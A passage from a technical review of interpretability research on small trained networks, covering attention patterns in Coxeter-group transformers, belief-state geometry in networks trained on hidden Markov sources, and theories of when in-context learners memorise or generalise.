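The rank-one theorem would have been more useful, because it would have given Wu and colleagues both the product rule and the low rank, which were early steps towards their formula. They had to guess the product rule by analogy with modular addition and then check it. But the theorem doesn't imply that the remaining vectors form a finite set that the group permutes, which is where the cosets come from. A theory of training would have had to include the ReLU to predict the cosets. It would also have had to explain the 45 networks that the ρ-set account doesn't fit.

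### Results suggested by a trained network

A trained network can also lead researchers to facts about the task itself. In *Can Small Transformers Learn the Language of Coxeter Groups?*, Grigsby, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied the symmetries of a plane tiled with equilateral triangles. These symmetries form an infinite group generated by three reflections, a₁, a₂ and a₃. Each symmetry can be written as many different strings of these letters. For instance, a₁a₂a₁ and a₂a₁a₂ are the same symmetry, and no shorter string gives it.

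The researchers trained one-layer transformers to find which letters can come first, or last, in a shortest string for a given symmetry. An algorithm for processing such strings, known since 1993, implicitly finds these letters. They trained their best networks on strings of up to 36 letters in a standard form, the alphabetically first of the shortest strings for each symmetry.

When the task was to find the possible last letters, attention from the end of the string alternated, favouring positions an even number of steps back. This led Grigsby and colleagues to a rule for any shortest string of two or more letters. The final letter is always a possible last letter, and the only other candidate is the letter before it. That letter qualifies exactly when some letter an even number of steps from the end matches the letter two places before it. In a₁a₂a₁, the last letter matches the first, so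 a₂ is also a possible last letter.

For possible first letters, attention concentrated on the beginning of the string. The researchers conjectured that the first six letters of the standard form always determine the answer. The network stayed accurate when they hid all but the first five letters, which supported the conjecture.

The attention patterns suggested both statements, which Grigsby and colleagues then proved without the network's help. Neither statement follows immediately from the known algorithm, although the researchers think experts probably know both already. They haven't worked out how the network computes its answers, and they leave open whether it contains the 1993 algorithm.

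## Predicting the geometry of belief states in networks trained on hidden Markov sources

A hidden Markov source is random, so a network trained on it can at best predict the right probabilities for the next symbol, whereas a network trained to multiply group elements has one correct answer to learn for each input. Those probabilities depend on the state of the source, which the network has to infer from the symbols so far. Theorists can calculate what a perfect observer would infer about the state from every string, plot the results, and look for the same shape inside a trained network.

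### Updating a belief by hand

A hidden Markov source moves at random between unseen states and emits a symbol at each step. An observer who knows the source's probabilities but sees only its symbols can keep a belief state, a list of the probabilities that the source is now in each state.

Several of the experiments use a source called Mess3, which has states 1, 2 and 3 and emits A, B or C. In one version, the source stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the symbol that matches its new state (A for 1, B for 2, C for 3) with probability 0.85, and each of the other two with probability 0.075. Multiplying these numbers gives the probability of every combination of move and symbol:

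| Current state | A, to 1 | A, to 2 | A, to 3 | B, to 1 | B, to 2 | B, to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 |
| 2 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 | 0.765 | 0.00375 |
| 3 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 |

The three columns for a symbol s form its matrix, T(s). To update a belief η after seeing s, the observer multiplies it by that matrix and then normalises, which means dividing by the total so that the probabilities add up to one:

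η′ = η T(s) / (sum of the entries of η T(s))

Suppose an observer starts with no information, so that η is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and sees A and then B:

1. Multiplying by T(A) gives (0.283, 0.025, 0.025). The total, 1/3, is the probability of seeing an A. Dividing by it gives the belief (0.85, 0.075, 0.075).
2. Multiplying that by T(B) gives (0.0579, 0.0967, 0.0085). The first entry, for example, is 0.85 × 0.0675 + 0.075 × 0.00375 + 0.075 × 0.00375. The total is 0.163, and dividing by it gives (0.355, 0.593, 0.052).

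State 1 is still fairly likely after the B, because this source rarely changes state and the B may have been one of state 1's less typical symbols. The order of the symbols also matters, since the first two probabilities would be swapped if the B had come before the A.

### Why the beliefs form a fractal

With three states, a belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The general shape is called a simplex, and with four states it is a tetrahedron.

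If an observer is certain of state 1 and then sees A, its belief becomes (0.990, 0.005, 0.005). If it was certain of state 2, its belief becomes (0.374, 0.593, 0.033), and if it was certain of state 3, (0.374, 0.033, 0.593). These three points are the corners of a smaller triangle, and seeing A moves every possible belief into it. B and C have their own smaller triangles, which lie towards the other two corners of the full triangle of beliefs and partly overlap with the first.

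Each possible second symbol shrinks all three triangles into its own triangle, so there are nine after two symbols, 27 after three, and so on. The beliefs an observer can reach therefore repeat the same pattern at ever smaller scales, forming a fractal. This happens because no symbol reveals for certain which state Mess3 is in. Some other sources have only a finite number of reachable beliefs, which appear as scattered points.

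### Finding the figure in the residual stream

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next symbol from this version of Mess3. They proposed that its residual stream would represent the fractal linearly, meaning that one fixed linear map would turn the activations into the correct beliefs.

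For strings of up to ten symbols, they calculated the belief and recorded the 64-dimensional vector at the end of the last layer. They then used ordinary linear regression to find the best W and c in

belief ≈ W · activation + c

The same W and c have to work for every string. The fitted points closely reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

A regression from 64 dimensions can find patterns that mean little, so Shai and colleagues ran several controls. The fit was poor at the start of training and improved gradually as the network's predictions improved. When they fitted the map to 20% of the data, the error on the other 80% was similar. They also shuffled the beliefs, which kept the target fractal the same but assigned each string the wrong point in it. The regression then placed every string near the centre of the triangle.

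In Mess3, different beliefs always give different predictions for the next symbol, so the output alone could account for much of the geometry. In other sources, different beliefs can give the same next-symbol prediction. One such source repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who starts with no information and sees 0 then 1 knows that the random bit comes next. After seeing 1 then 0, the observer can't tell whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 comes next. In both cases, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but only the first history guarantees that the symbol after that will be 0.

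For their second experiment, Shai and colleagues used a source with many such ties. It emits two random bits and then their XOR, which is 1 if the two bits differ, and an observer can reach 36 different beliefs about it. The geometry of these beliefs appeared when the researchers joined the activations of all the layers into one long vector, but not in the last layer or any other single layer. Distances between the true beliefs accounted for 95% of the variance in the distances between the network's representations of them, while distances between the next-symbol predictions accounted for only 31%.

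A good fit is easier to achieve with the joined layers than it was for Mess3, because the joined layers have at least 256 dimensions (four layers of 64), and a linear map from that many dimensions could place 36 well-separated clusters almost anywhere. But a single layer also has more than 36 dimensions, and the fit failed there, so having more dimensions than clusters doesn't guarantee a good fit.

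### What was fixed before training

The belief figure depends only on the source, so researchers can draw it without a trained network and have no free parameters for adjusting its shape. Only W and c come from the network. In that sense the figure is a strong prediction about the network's representation, because arbitrary activations would be very unlikely to match it.

The evidence for when the prediction was made is weaker. Shai and colleagues write that they "anticipate and then find" the geometry, but they also describe training the transformers before using the theory to make predictions about them. They don't mention a dated record of the prediction, and they set no error above which it would have failed. By their own account they made the prediction in advance, but they didn't register it.

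The theory also implies that the beliefs should be somewhere in the network, but doesn't specify a layer. Shai and colleagues explain the XOR result by noting that the last layer can drop distinctions that don't affect the next symbol. This is reasonable, but they offer it alongside the result rather than as a prediction made beforehand. Nor does the theory imply that the beliefs are represented linearly. An existing hand-built transformer predicts the XOR source perfectly without representing them that way, so Shai and colleagues call the linear form a non-trivial empirical finding.

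### How attention distorts the update

The exact update is sequential, since the effect of a B depends on the belief that the earlier symbols left behind. A one-layer transformer can't work in this way, because its attention head reads each earlier symbol separately and adds up the results. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out the best that such a sum could do. They start from π, the belief of an observer who has seen nothing, and add an independent correction for each symbol seen:

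constrained belief = π + Σ [P(state now | symbol at position j) − π]

where the sum runs over the positions j so far. One of their networks learned a version of Mess3 that moves to each of the other states with probability 0.15 and emits the matching symbol with probability 0.6. After A and then B, the exact belief for this source is (0.316, 0.513, 0.171), while the sum of separate corrections gives (0.347, 0.527, 0.127). The difference is small here, but over all strings the constrained beliefs form a visibly different fractal.

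The formula also determines how the attention head should behave. If m is the probability of moving to each of the other two states, then a symbol's correction is multiplied by 1 − 3m at every step, so a symbol n places back should receive attention in proportion to (1 − 3m)ⁿ. With m = 0.15, each symbol should receive 55% as much attention as the one after it. The attention should depend on distance alone, and the vector that the head copies from each symbol should point towards that symbol's corner of the triangle.

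Piotrowski and colleagues found the predicted geometry in the trained network. After attention, the residual stream contained the constrained fractal, which the MLP then transformed into the fractal of exact beliefs.

When m is above 1/3, the factor 1 − 3m is negative, so the corrections should alternate between positive and negative. At m = 1/2, for example, the source always leaves its current state, so evidence that it was in state 1 a moment ago is evidence that it isn't there now. Attention weights can't be negative, and networks with one head performed worse on such sources and learned an incomplete figure. Networks with two heads solved the problem by using one head to add the corrections from even distances and the other to subtract those from odd distances.

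The match was closest when the source emitted the matching symbol with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and gradually worsened outside that range. The starting vectors at the first two positions lay along the predicted line but pointed in the opposite direction, which Piotrowski and colleagues can't yet explain. They also have no formula for what the MLP does.

This work comes closer to predicting an algorithm than any other work on belief states, because it covers individual parts of the network and what they pass on. But Piotrowski and colleagues saw the exponential decay in trained networks before they adopted the formula, so their account of the decay is a retrodiction. They then derived the other details from the formula. The need for a second head is the most predictive part, since it follows from a property of the source that anyone can calculate in advance.

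### Sources that no finite set of states can generate

Some random sources can't be generated by any machine with a finite number of hidden states, but have a simple description if beliefs don't have to be probabilities. The observer still keeps a list of numbers, and after each symbol multiplies it by that symbol's matrix and normalises the result. The numbers can be negative, as long as the description gives the correct probabilities for strings of symbols.

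Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, studied two such sources. The first, Bloch Walk, has four symbols and could be generated by a single quantum bit. An observer's belief is a point on a disk. From the centre, the symbols 0, 1, 2 and 3 move the point up, down, right and left respectively. With the settings in their experiments, a 0 moves it from (0, 0) to (0, 0.27), and a 2 then moves it to (0.27, −0.26). The probability that the next symbol will be 0 is 0.25 + 0.069 × the point's height. Not even a finite quantum system could generate the other source, Moon, but an observer's belief about it also fits into a list of three numbers.

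The theory predicts that networks trained on these sources will use the compact description. They can do this without quantum hardware because activations are ordinary numbers that can be negative. Riechers and colleagues trained transformers and three kinds of recurrent network, and a linear map recovered the predicted figure in every case. For transformers and LSTMs, they also compared the angles between pairs of beliefs, and the network's angles accounted for at least 99% of the variance in the true angles.

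Riechers and colleagues also tested a conventional rival model that remembers only the last three symbols. For Bloch Walk its beliefs have 64 dimensions, as many as the networks' internal vectors, yet they fitted much worse, with 36% to 56% of the variance explained across the two sources. This rival was easy to beat because most pairs of its beliefs are either identical or at right angles, so it could hardly match a network that moves smoothly between histories. The better evidence is that the same two-dimensional disk appeared in architectures that process a string in very different ways. Shai and colleagues had said in 2024 that they expected the geometry to depend little on the architecture.

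### Ten dimensions or 242

Real data usually mix several independent factors, and representing a joint belief about all of them takes very many dimensions. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) examines how a network would deal with this.

Take two sources with two states each. Together they have four combined states, and a belief about those has three free dimensions, because the four probabilities must add up to one. If the sources are independent, however, two numbers are enough, namely the probability that each source is in its first state. Multiplying these recovers the other probabilities. A network could therefore use a joint code, with the full list of combinations, or a factored code, with a separate belief about each source. For sources with d₁, d₂, … dimensions each, the two codes need

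joint: (d₁ × d₂ × …) − 1

factored: (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + …

The factored code loses no information as long as the sources stay independent once the observer has seen the symbols. Otherwise it loses some. For example, if two sources are always in the same state but the observer doesn't know which, the separate beliefs about each are 50–50, as they would be for two unrelated sources.

The experiments ran five sources side by side, three Mess3 and two Bloch Walk. The belief about each source has three entries, so the joint code needs 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 − 1 = 242 dimensions and the factored code needs 5 × 2 = 10. At each step, the researchers combined the five symbols into a single token, one of 3³ × 4² = 432 possible combinations. The network received only an arbitrary number for each combination, with no label showing that it stood for five separate symbols.

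The researchers counted the dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the network's activations. The count should be 10 for a network with the factored code and 135 for one with the joint code. For the transformer, it was about 100 at the start of training, then fell sharply and settled at 11. The main networks had only 120 dimensions, too few for the whole joint code, but larger networks with 480 also learned the factored code.

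The theory also predicts that the five beliefs will occupy perpendicular subspaces, so that changing one does not affect the others. To test this, the researchers varied the symbols of one source while holding the other four fixed. The dimensions measured for each source added up to 14, compared with 12 when all five were measured together, so the subspaces were nearly perpendicular but overlapped slightly. The separation began before the first layer. The vectors for the 432 tokens used only about 12 dimensions, the number needed to encode each source's symbols separately: two for each three-symbol source and three for each four-symbol one.

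In another experiment, the sources formed a chain in which each source's behaviour depended on the symbols emitted by the sources before it. The beliefs about each source can still be separated, because the token reveals all the symbols that matter. The network's representation again ended up with about 10 dimensions.

For five independent sources, a network needs far fewer dimensions than the smallest generator of the data has states. This corrects a 2024 suggestion by Shai and colleagues that a network with the lowest possible loss would probably need as many dimensions as that generator has states.

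### Factoring when it costs accuracy

Shai and colleagues (2026) tested whether transformers would use the factored code even when it loses information. They replaced some tokens with random ones, so an observer has to consider whether a surprising token is genuine. Only a genuine token carries information, and it carries information about all five sources at once. This makes the beliefs about the sources depend on each other, and a separate belief for each source leaves out that dependence.

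The experiments replaced up to 50% of tokens with random ones. At every replacement rate, the transformer's representation first collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. It stayed there at low rates, but at higher rates it gradually expanded as the transformer improved its predictions by tracking the links between sources. Even with half the tokens random, the transformer's final use of dimensions looked more like the factored code than the joint one.

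Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers are biased toward factored representations, even when these are less accurate. The early collapse does show that transformers learn the factored code first, but there may be a simpler reason. The separate beliefs probably account for most of the possible improvement in the loss, and gradient descent often learns first what reduces the loss most, as it did with the strongest frequencies in modular addition. Telling these two explanations apart would require data in which the links between sources matter more for prediction than the sources themselves.

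Recurrent networks factored less cleanly than transformers. In a simple recurrent network with 32 units, about 10 dimensions captured 95% of the variation in activations, as in the transformers. With 64 units it took about 16, and an LSTM's activations spread over more dimensions even with 32 units. A recurrent network with 256 units had room for the joint code, but its activations were still much closer to the factored pattern. The factored code is therefore a good first guess for recurrent networks too, but the exact number of dimensions also depends on the network's architecture and size, which the theory doesn't cover.

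### Random walks on a grid

All of these sources follow the same rules at every step, but *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) tests a related idea on walks that must end at a given point after 20 steps. Each walk starts at the centre of a square grid. The network is given up to eight moves and predicts the next one.

In the simplest version, the walker has to return to the centre after 20 steps. Its position and the number of steps taken are all one needs to know about the past to predict its future moves. After eight steps, a walker four squares to the right of the centre has 12 left, and its next move is left with probability 4/9, up or down with probability 2/9 each, and right with probability 1/9. The probabilities for the next move don't always depend on the number of steps left. For example, a walker at the centre is equally likely to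 go in any direction whether it has 18 steps left or 12.

In other versions, the walker finished at one of two points, or had to avoid obstacles. The researchers placed the obstacles so that three positions allowed the same next moves with the same probabilities, but the walker's later path depended on which one it was in. This repeats the test done with the XOR source.

The trained transformers predicted as well as possible. Immediately after attention, a linear probe could read the walker's coordinates divided by the number of steps, and the logarithm of the number of steps. A head that attends equally to all the moves would produce the divided coordinates, since they equal the average move. Near the output, the residual stream instead held the quantities that determine the next move. The representation after attention was almost the same in every version, with similarity scores of 0.95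 to 0.97 out of 1, but the representation after the MLP differed much more between versions.

The idea of belief states thus holds up on a different kind of data, but knowing that the network needs the position and the time isn't enough to predict whether it will store the position itself or the position divided by the time. The representation also depends on the architecture. Recurrent networks predicted equally well but didn't form a separate stage containing only the position and time. This doesn't contradict Riechers and colleagues, who joined the activations of all the layers before looking for a belief, and so weren't testing whether it had a separate stage.

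### Would any good predictor look like this?

One could object that these results were inevitable. A perfect predictor must at some point distinguish between histories that lead to different futures, and the belief state captures just those distinctions. Finding it in a network that predicts well might only confirm that training worked.

For recurrent networks this is essentially a theorem, because everything they will later need from the past has to pass through the hidden state. Shai and colleagues (2024) note that the argument is less clear for transformers, which can look back at the original symbols at any time. Even where a network must carry the information, the argument does not settle what form that information takes, and the experiments tested more specific claims about this form.

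Linearity is one of those claims, as the hand-built XOR network shows. Finding it near the output is less informative, because a network's final scores are a linear function of its last activations, so any quantity that is linear in those scores must also be linearly readable from those activations. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* makes this point about its own last-layer results. The more informative cases are those in which the network keeps a distinction that isn't needed to predict the next symbol.

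The objection also doesn't explain why the networks used 11 dimensions instead of 135. With independent sources, the joint and factored codes contain exactly the same information, so the need for information doesn't favor either one. The readout may explain part of the difference. To get the probability of a token, the network has to multiply the probabilities of five symbols, and because its scores are logarithms, it can do this by adding five separate contributions. This favors keeping the five beliefs separate near the output, but it is a result of the architecture rather than of the information the network needs.

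The objection also applies only to a network that has finished learning. It doesn't imply that a transformer trained on noisy data will pass through a ten-dimensional stage before it learns to do better, and it doesn't rule out features that prediction doesn't need. Showing that a network lacks such features requires a separate test.

### From a figure to an algorithm

The fractal, the disk and the count of ten dimensions are predictions about how a network represents its beliefs, not how it computes them. The same shapes appeared in both LSTMs and transformers, so we can't infer the steps a network took from the shape alone.

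One-layer transformers and LSTMs both end up with the fractal, but they compute beliefs in different ways. In the transformers of Piotrowski and colleagues, the attention heads read only the starting vectors of the earlier symbols. The belief formed at one position therefore has no effect on later positions, and the network works out each new belief from scratch. An LSTM has to update its previous belief instead.

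Predicting the algorithm for Mess3 would require describing every step from symbols to beliefs. The constrained formula covers the steps up to the end of attention. For the MLP that follows, the theory determines what it should output for each sum, but not how its neurons compute that output.

In deeper transformers, such as the four-layer ones in the 2024 study, either method is possible, because later positions can use beliefs computed at earlier ones. Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether their networks carry out the belief update. Activation patching could help distinguish the two methods. One could take the vector that a network forms after A and then B, paste it into the same layer and position of a run on B and then A, and let both runs continue with the same symbols. If later positions use the stored belief, their predictions should shift towards those for A and then B.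 If they use the original symbols instead, the patch should change only the prediction at the patched position.

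## Predicting from data whether a network memorises or infers

Each network in the belief-state experiments learned one random source and only had to infer that source's current state. If the training sequences come from many sources, the network also has to work out which source produced the sequence. It could memorise every source in the training data and pick the one that best fits the sequence so far. Or it could ignore the training sources and estimate the probabilities from the sequence alone, which also works for new sources. Both are forms of in-context learning, in which a trained network adapts to its input without changing its weights.

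Both strategies have explicit formulas, so researchers have tried to use the number of sources and the length of training to predict which one a network will follow.

### Two ways to guess the next ball

Suppose each source is an urn of red and blue balls. The network receives a series of draws from one urn, made with replacement, and predicts the colour of the next ball. The training pool contains two urns, one 90% red and the other 20% red.

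The memorising predictor averages over the urns in the pool:

P(red) = Σ P(urn | draws so far) × (share of red in that urn)

The generalising predictor uses only the draws:

P(red) = (reds seen + 1) / (balls seen + number of colours)

The added 1 comes from assuming that every mixture of colours is equally likely before the first draw.

After three reds and a blue, the memorising predictor compares the probability of those draws under each urn, which is 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.0729 for the first and 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.0064 for the second. The first urn therefore gets 92% of the weight, and the predicted probability of red is 0.92 × 0.9 + 0.08 × 0.2, or about 0.84. The generalising predictor gives 4/6, or about 0.67.

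| Draws | True share of red | Memorising | Generalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 red, 1 blue, from the first urn | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 10 red, 10 blue, from a new urn | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The memorising predictor needs fewer draws to get close to the true proportion when the urn comes from the pool. Given the new urn, it assigns almost all the probability to the 20% urn, and further draws only increase that probability. Training never penalises this mistake, because every training sequence comes from the pool. If the pool contains thousands of urns, the two predictors give nearly the same answers, but the memorising one has to store every urn.

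### How networks come to count pairs

In a Markov chain, the next symbol depends on the current one, so a network can count either single symbols (unigrams) or pairs of neighbouring symbols (bigrams). In the sequence ABABABA, three of the seven symbols are B, so the unigram estimate that B comes next is 0.43. But B has followed A all three times, so the bigram estimate, with the same added counts as before, is (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.8.

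In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) drew a new random Markov chain for every training sequence, so there was no fixed pool of chains to memorise. Their two-layer transformers, which had attention but no MLPs, first gave every symbol the same probability. They soon moved to unigram estimates and stayed there for a long time before switching abruptly to bigram estimates. One-layer transformers never made that switch. When each symbol depended on the previous two, larger transformers went through unigram and bigram estimates before they learned trigram estimates.

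The final mechanism is an induction head spread over the two layers, but it averages what followed every earlier occurrence of the current symbol instead of copying what followed just one. Edelman and colleagues wrote down weights that implement this circuit, and the attention in their trained networks matched the circuit's.

"The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads" suggests that the unigram solution may delay networks in learning to use bigrams. Networks trained on chains where unigram counts carry no information learned to use bigrams much faster, even when tested on the original chains. The paper's analysis of a simplified network also predicts that before the first layer learns to look back one position, it should favour looking back any odd number of positions, although only looking back one position is useful. The same pattern appeared in real transformers shortly before the induction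 head formed.

### Deriving the time of the switch

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, derived how long the switch to bigrams should take. They reduced a two-layer transformer to a few parameters, two of which drive the switch. One sets how strongly the first layer attends to the previous symbol, and the other sets how strongly the second layer looks for matches. Neither seems useful without the other, so by a rough calculation, training would not increase either while the network is on the unigram plateau.

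A more careful calculation shows two slight biases in the right direction. In a random chain, the next symbol is a little more likely than usual to repeat the one before the current symbol, so attending to the previous position helps slightly. Looking for matches also helps slightly, even before the first layer has learned anything, because symbols that tend to follow the current symbol appear slightly more often than average after stretches that contain it. On long sequences, the second bias is stronger than the first.

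Two predictions follow. If training scores only the last symbol of each sequence, the time until the switch should grow in proportion to n/log n, where n is the sequence length. Going from 128 symbols to 1,024 should take a little under six times as long, instead of eight. Both the simplified network and a transformer without its first MLP followed this rule. Second, if the researchers redraw the second-to-last symbol at random, which removes the first bias, attention to the previous symbol should grow with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it. It did so in their simulations.

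Gibson and colleagues already knew that the switch happens and which circuit it produces, but they didn't know the timing rule or the effect of redrawing a symbol. They acknowledge that more elaborate optimisers and position encodings introduce effects that are missing from the theory.

### Four strategies and a map

In 2023, Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on finite sets of linear regression problems and found that the networks behaved like the memorising predictor when the number of problems was below a threshold, and like the generalising one above it. The same year, Singh and colleagues found that a network can learn to generalise from context and then lose the ability with further training, an effect known as transience.

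Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, reproduced both effects with one task. They trained two-layer transformers on pools of 4 to 2,048 Markov chains with ten states each, and considered four strategies:

| | Counts single symbols | Counts pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieves chains from the pool | Unigram retrieval | Bigram retrieval |
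| Uses only the sequence | Unigram inference | Bigram inference |

The first test checked whether a network used pairs by shuffling its input, which changes the pairs but not how often each symbol appears. The second checked whether it used the pool of training chains by giving it a sequence from a new chain and measuring whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to an equal number of freshly drawn ones. The two tests divided the map of pool size against training time into four regions, one for each strategy.

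Networks trained on small pools of chains ended up retrieving chains, while those trained on large pools used bigram inference. At intermediate pool sizes, networks learned bigram inference and then slowly went back to retrieval. With 128 chains, the error on new chains dropped sharply after about 600 training steps and later rose again.

Park and colleagues could reproduce a network's outputs almost perfectly as a weighted average of the four strategies. Weights fitted on sequences from the pool also predicted how the network would perform on new chains. But they had to fit the weights separately for each pool size and each moment in training, so the method can't forecast what an untrained network will learn. The boundaries between strategies also depended on the network and the chains. A network four times as wide needed a pool 16 times as large before bigram inference appeared, and with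 two-state chains it hardly appeared even in a pool of 2,048 chains.

### Trading loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, replaced the separately fitted weights with a formula. They treat training as if an ideal statistician were weighing two hypotheses, the memorising predictor M and the generalising predictor G, but with two handicaps that neural networks are known to have. The network's prediction is then

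w · M + (1 − w) · G, with w = 1/(1 + e^(−η))

and η, which measures how strongly the network favours memorising, is

η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β)

The first term is the evidence for memorising. N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is on the training sequences. An ideal statistician's evidence would grow in proportion to N. The exponent 1 − α accounts for the first handicap, which is that networks learn less and less from each additional example.

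The second term penalises complexity and represents the second handicap, a bias towards simple solutions. K_M and K_G are the lengths of the shortest programs that carry out each strategy. Nobody can compute these lengths exactly, so Wurgaft and colleagues wrote a program for each predictor, compressed it along with any data it needs, and used the size of the smallest file. The memorising program has to include every urn, so its file grows with the pool.

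Early in training there is little evidence, so the penalty decides and the network generalises. If memorising has any advantage in loss, the evidence eventually outweighs the penalty, which would explain transience. The crossover comes at η = 0, or

N* = (complexity penalty / (γ ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

A larger pool delays the crossover by raising the penalty and by making the predictors more alike, which shrinks ΔL. If α were 0.5, a pool that doubled the penalty and halved ΔL would take 16 times as long to memorise.

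One can calculate both predictors, their losses and their file sizes without training a network, but α, β and γ have to come from networks already trained.

### How well three numbers fit

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on three tasks. The first used urns with 8 to 16 colours. The second was linear regression, in which the network had to infer a hidden linear rule from noisy examples. In the third, the network had to label an item resembling one it had just seen. It could either recall the label from training or copy it from the context.

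They produced 72 maps of pool size against training time, varying the context length, the input size and sometimes the network width. Each map covered 11 training runs with pools of 4 to 4,096 sources, and they fitted the three parameters once per map. Park and colleagues' method would have needed more than 900 parameters for many of these maps.

The formula's predictions closely matched the networks' outputs. It explained 97% of the variance on average in linear regression, agreed with the network 92% of the time in classification, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the outputs in the urn task. The calculated weight w also correlated at 0.98 or higher with a direct measure of whether the network was closer to M or to G, even though the formula was not fitted to that measure. Leaving out any of the three parameters made the results worse.

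They fitted the parameters on 80% of the combinations of pool size and training time, held out the rest for checking, and report a close match on both sets. This is a fairly easy test, because the held-out combinations come from the same grid as the fitted ones, and a network's behaviour at one point in training is a good guide to its behaviour slightly later.

The formula doesn't apply to the earliest part of training, when a network follows neither strategy, and the researchers chose where that part ends by a rule of thumb. In three classification conditions, the formula underestimated how readily networks memorise small pools, so they multiplied the size of the generalising program by five. They also fitted the outputs only on sequences from the training pool, where both strategies do reasonably well, and left sequences from new sources for later work.

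### Forecasting the return to memorising

A harder test of the formula was its prediction that the time networks take to go back to memorising more than doubles when the pool doubles. In the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues trained networks for 2 million steps with 256 urns and 10 million steps with 512, compared with 100,000 steps in the main experiments. The crossover times grew in this way and mostly followed the predicted curve, but the two longest runs moved towards memorising more slowly than predicted.

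These runs also used a learning rate that decreased during training. With a constant learning rate, many networks levelled off before they had fully switched to memorising, which the formula doesn't predict. The decreasing rate brought them closer to the theory's predictions, but in linear regression the improvement depended on details such as the number of warm-up steps.

Wurgaft and colleagues also found that networks above the threshold that Raventós and colleagues identified were approaching both the generalising and the memorising predictor, but approached the memorising one faster. This contradicts Raventós and colleagues' conclusion that such networks only get closer to the generalising predictor, however long they train.

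They also found that β falls as networks get wider, so wider networks are penalised less for complexity and memorise more. This agrees with what Park and colleagues saw. But β is fitted to trained networks because the theory doesn't derive it from the width. To forecast what a network of a new width will do, one would have to train some networks of that width first or extrapolate from other widths.

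The formula is therefore a good way to extend results from some trained networks to others on the same task. It predicts much more about a network's outputs than whether the network will succeed on new sources, but it doesn't explain how the network computes them. Wurgaft and colleagues deliberately leave mechanisms out, and the formula couldn't identify one, because it fits both one-layer transformers on the urn task, which never form induction heads, and networks on tasks where generalisation relies on induction heads.

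### Looking for the two strategies inside

In preliminary work, Park and colleagues could reconstruct the pool's transition probabilities from a network's MLP neurons while it was retrieving chains, but not while it was using bigram inference.

Gibson and colleagues examined the same task in much more detail. They reproduced the four regions, then replaced the signal on one connection at a time with its average value and measured how much the output changed. This gave them a separate circuit for each strategy. The circuit for bigram inference was an induction head, while bigram retrieval used a different circuit, which they call a task recognition head:

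1. The first layer turns each pair of neighbouring symbols into a vector.
2. Attention in the second layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence. The result is a "task vector" that identifies the chain.
3. The last MLP combines the task vector with the current symbol to predict the next one.

They tested this by patching the task vector from a sequence generated by one chain into a run on a sequence from another. The network's predictions then followed the first chain's transition probabilities. Linear probes suggested that the vector holds the probability of each chain in the pool rather than transition probabilities. The memorising formula computes these same probabilities before it averages, so here the network matches an intermediate step of the formula as well as its output.

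Someone who saw only a network's outputs could identify its strategy as bigram inference and still be wrong about the circuit. Gibson and colleagues built a stripped-down network that could form a task recognition head but not an induction head. With a large pool and a long enough task vector, it generalised almost as well as the ideal bigram predictor. They also forced the second layer of a full transformer to attend evenly, which prevents an induction head from forming. The same four regions still appeared when the residual stream had about 100 dimensions, one for each possible pair of symbols.

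### A race between circuits

Gibson and colleagues also explain the boundaries differently. In their networks, the first boundary was at about 94 chains. Networks trained on fewer chains went straight from unigram inference to memorising, while those trained on more formed an induction head first. They attribute this to a race between the induction head, which takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, and memorising, which takes longer with more chains. Whichever circuit is ahead gets more of the gradient, so a small lead grows.

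To test this, they slowed the learning of the induction head without changing what the network can compute, and the boundary roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by giving the last MLP the identity of the chain, the boundary rose tenfold. The second result fits the complexity account too, since a network given the chain's identity has less to work out. The first is harder to reconcile with that account, because slowing one circuit doesn't change the loss or program length of either strategy. The formula could account for the shift only with new fitted values.

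Because of the race, the outcome also depends on the seed. Of 64 networks trained with 94 chains, some formed an induction head early and the others hadn't formed one after 50,000 steps. As with the bracket networks that learned different rules from the same data, a formula based only on pool size and training time can't distinguish these networks. Wurgaft and colleagues didn't test their formula on Markov chains, though, and expected it would need to cover all four strategies there.

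Above the first boundary, networks generalised and later returned to memorising, as the formula would suggest. But the two accounts disagree about very large pools. Under the formula, a network eventually memorises if doing so has any advantage in loss, even if this takes impossibly long. Gibson and colleagues propose a second boundary, at about 7,000 chains, above which their network can't memorise well enough to benefit, however long it trains. In the stripped-down network, this limit depended mainly on the length of the task vector and the depth of the last MLP. Nobody has observed the boundary directly. The figure of 7,000 was extrapolated from the growing delays in smaller pools, and a separate extrapolation from the share of chains memorised gave about 5,000.

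Reddy co-wrote both the 2025 and 2026 papers, and three members of Park's team also worked on the 2025 paper, so the replication is not fully independent.

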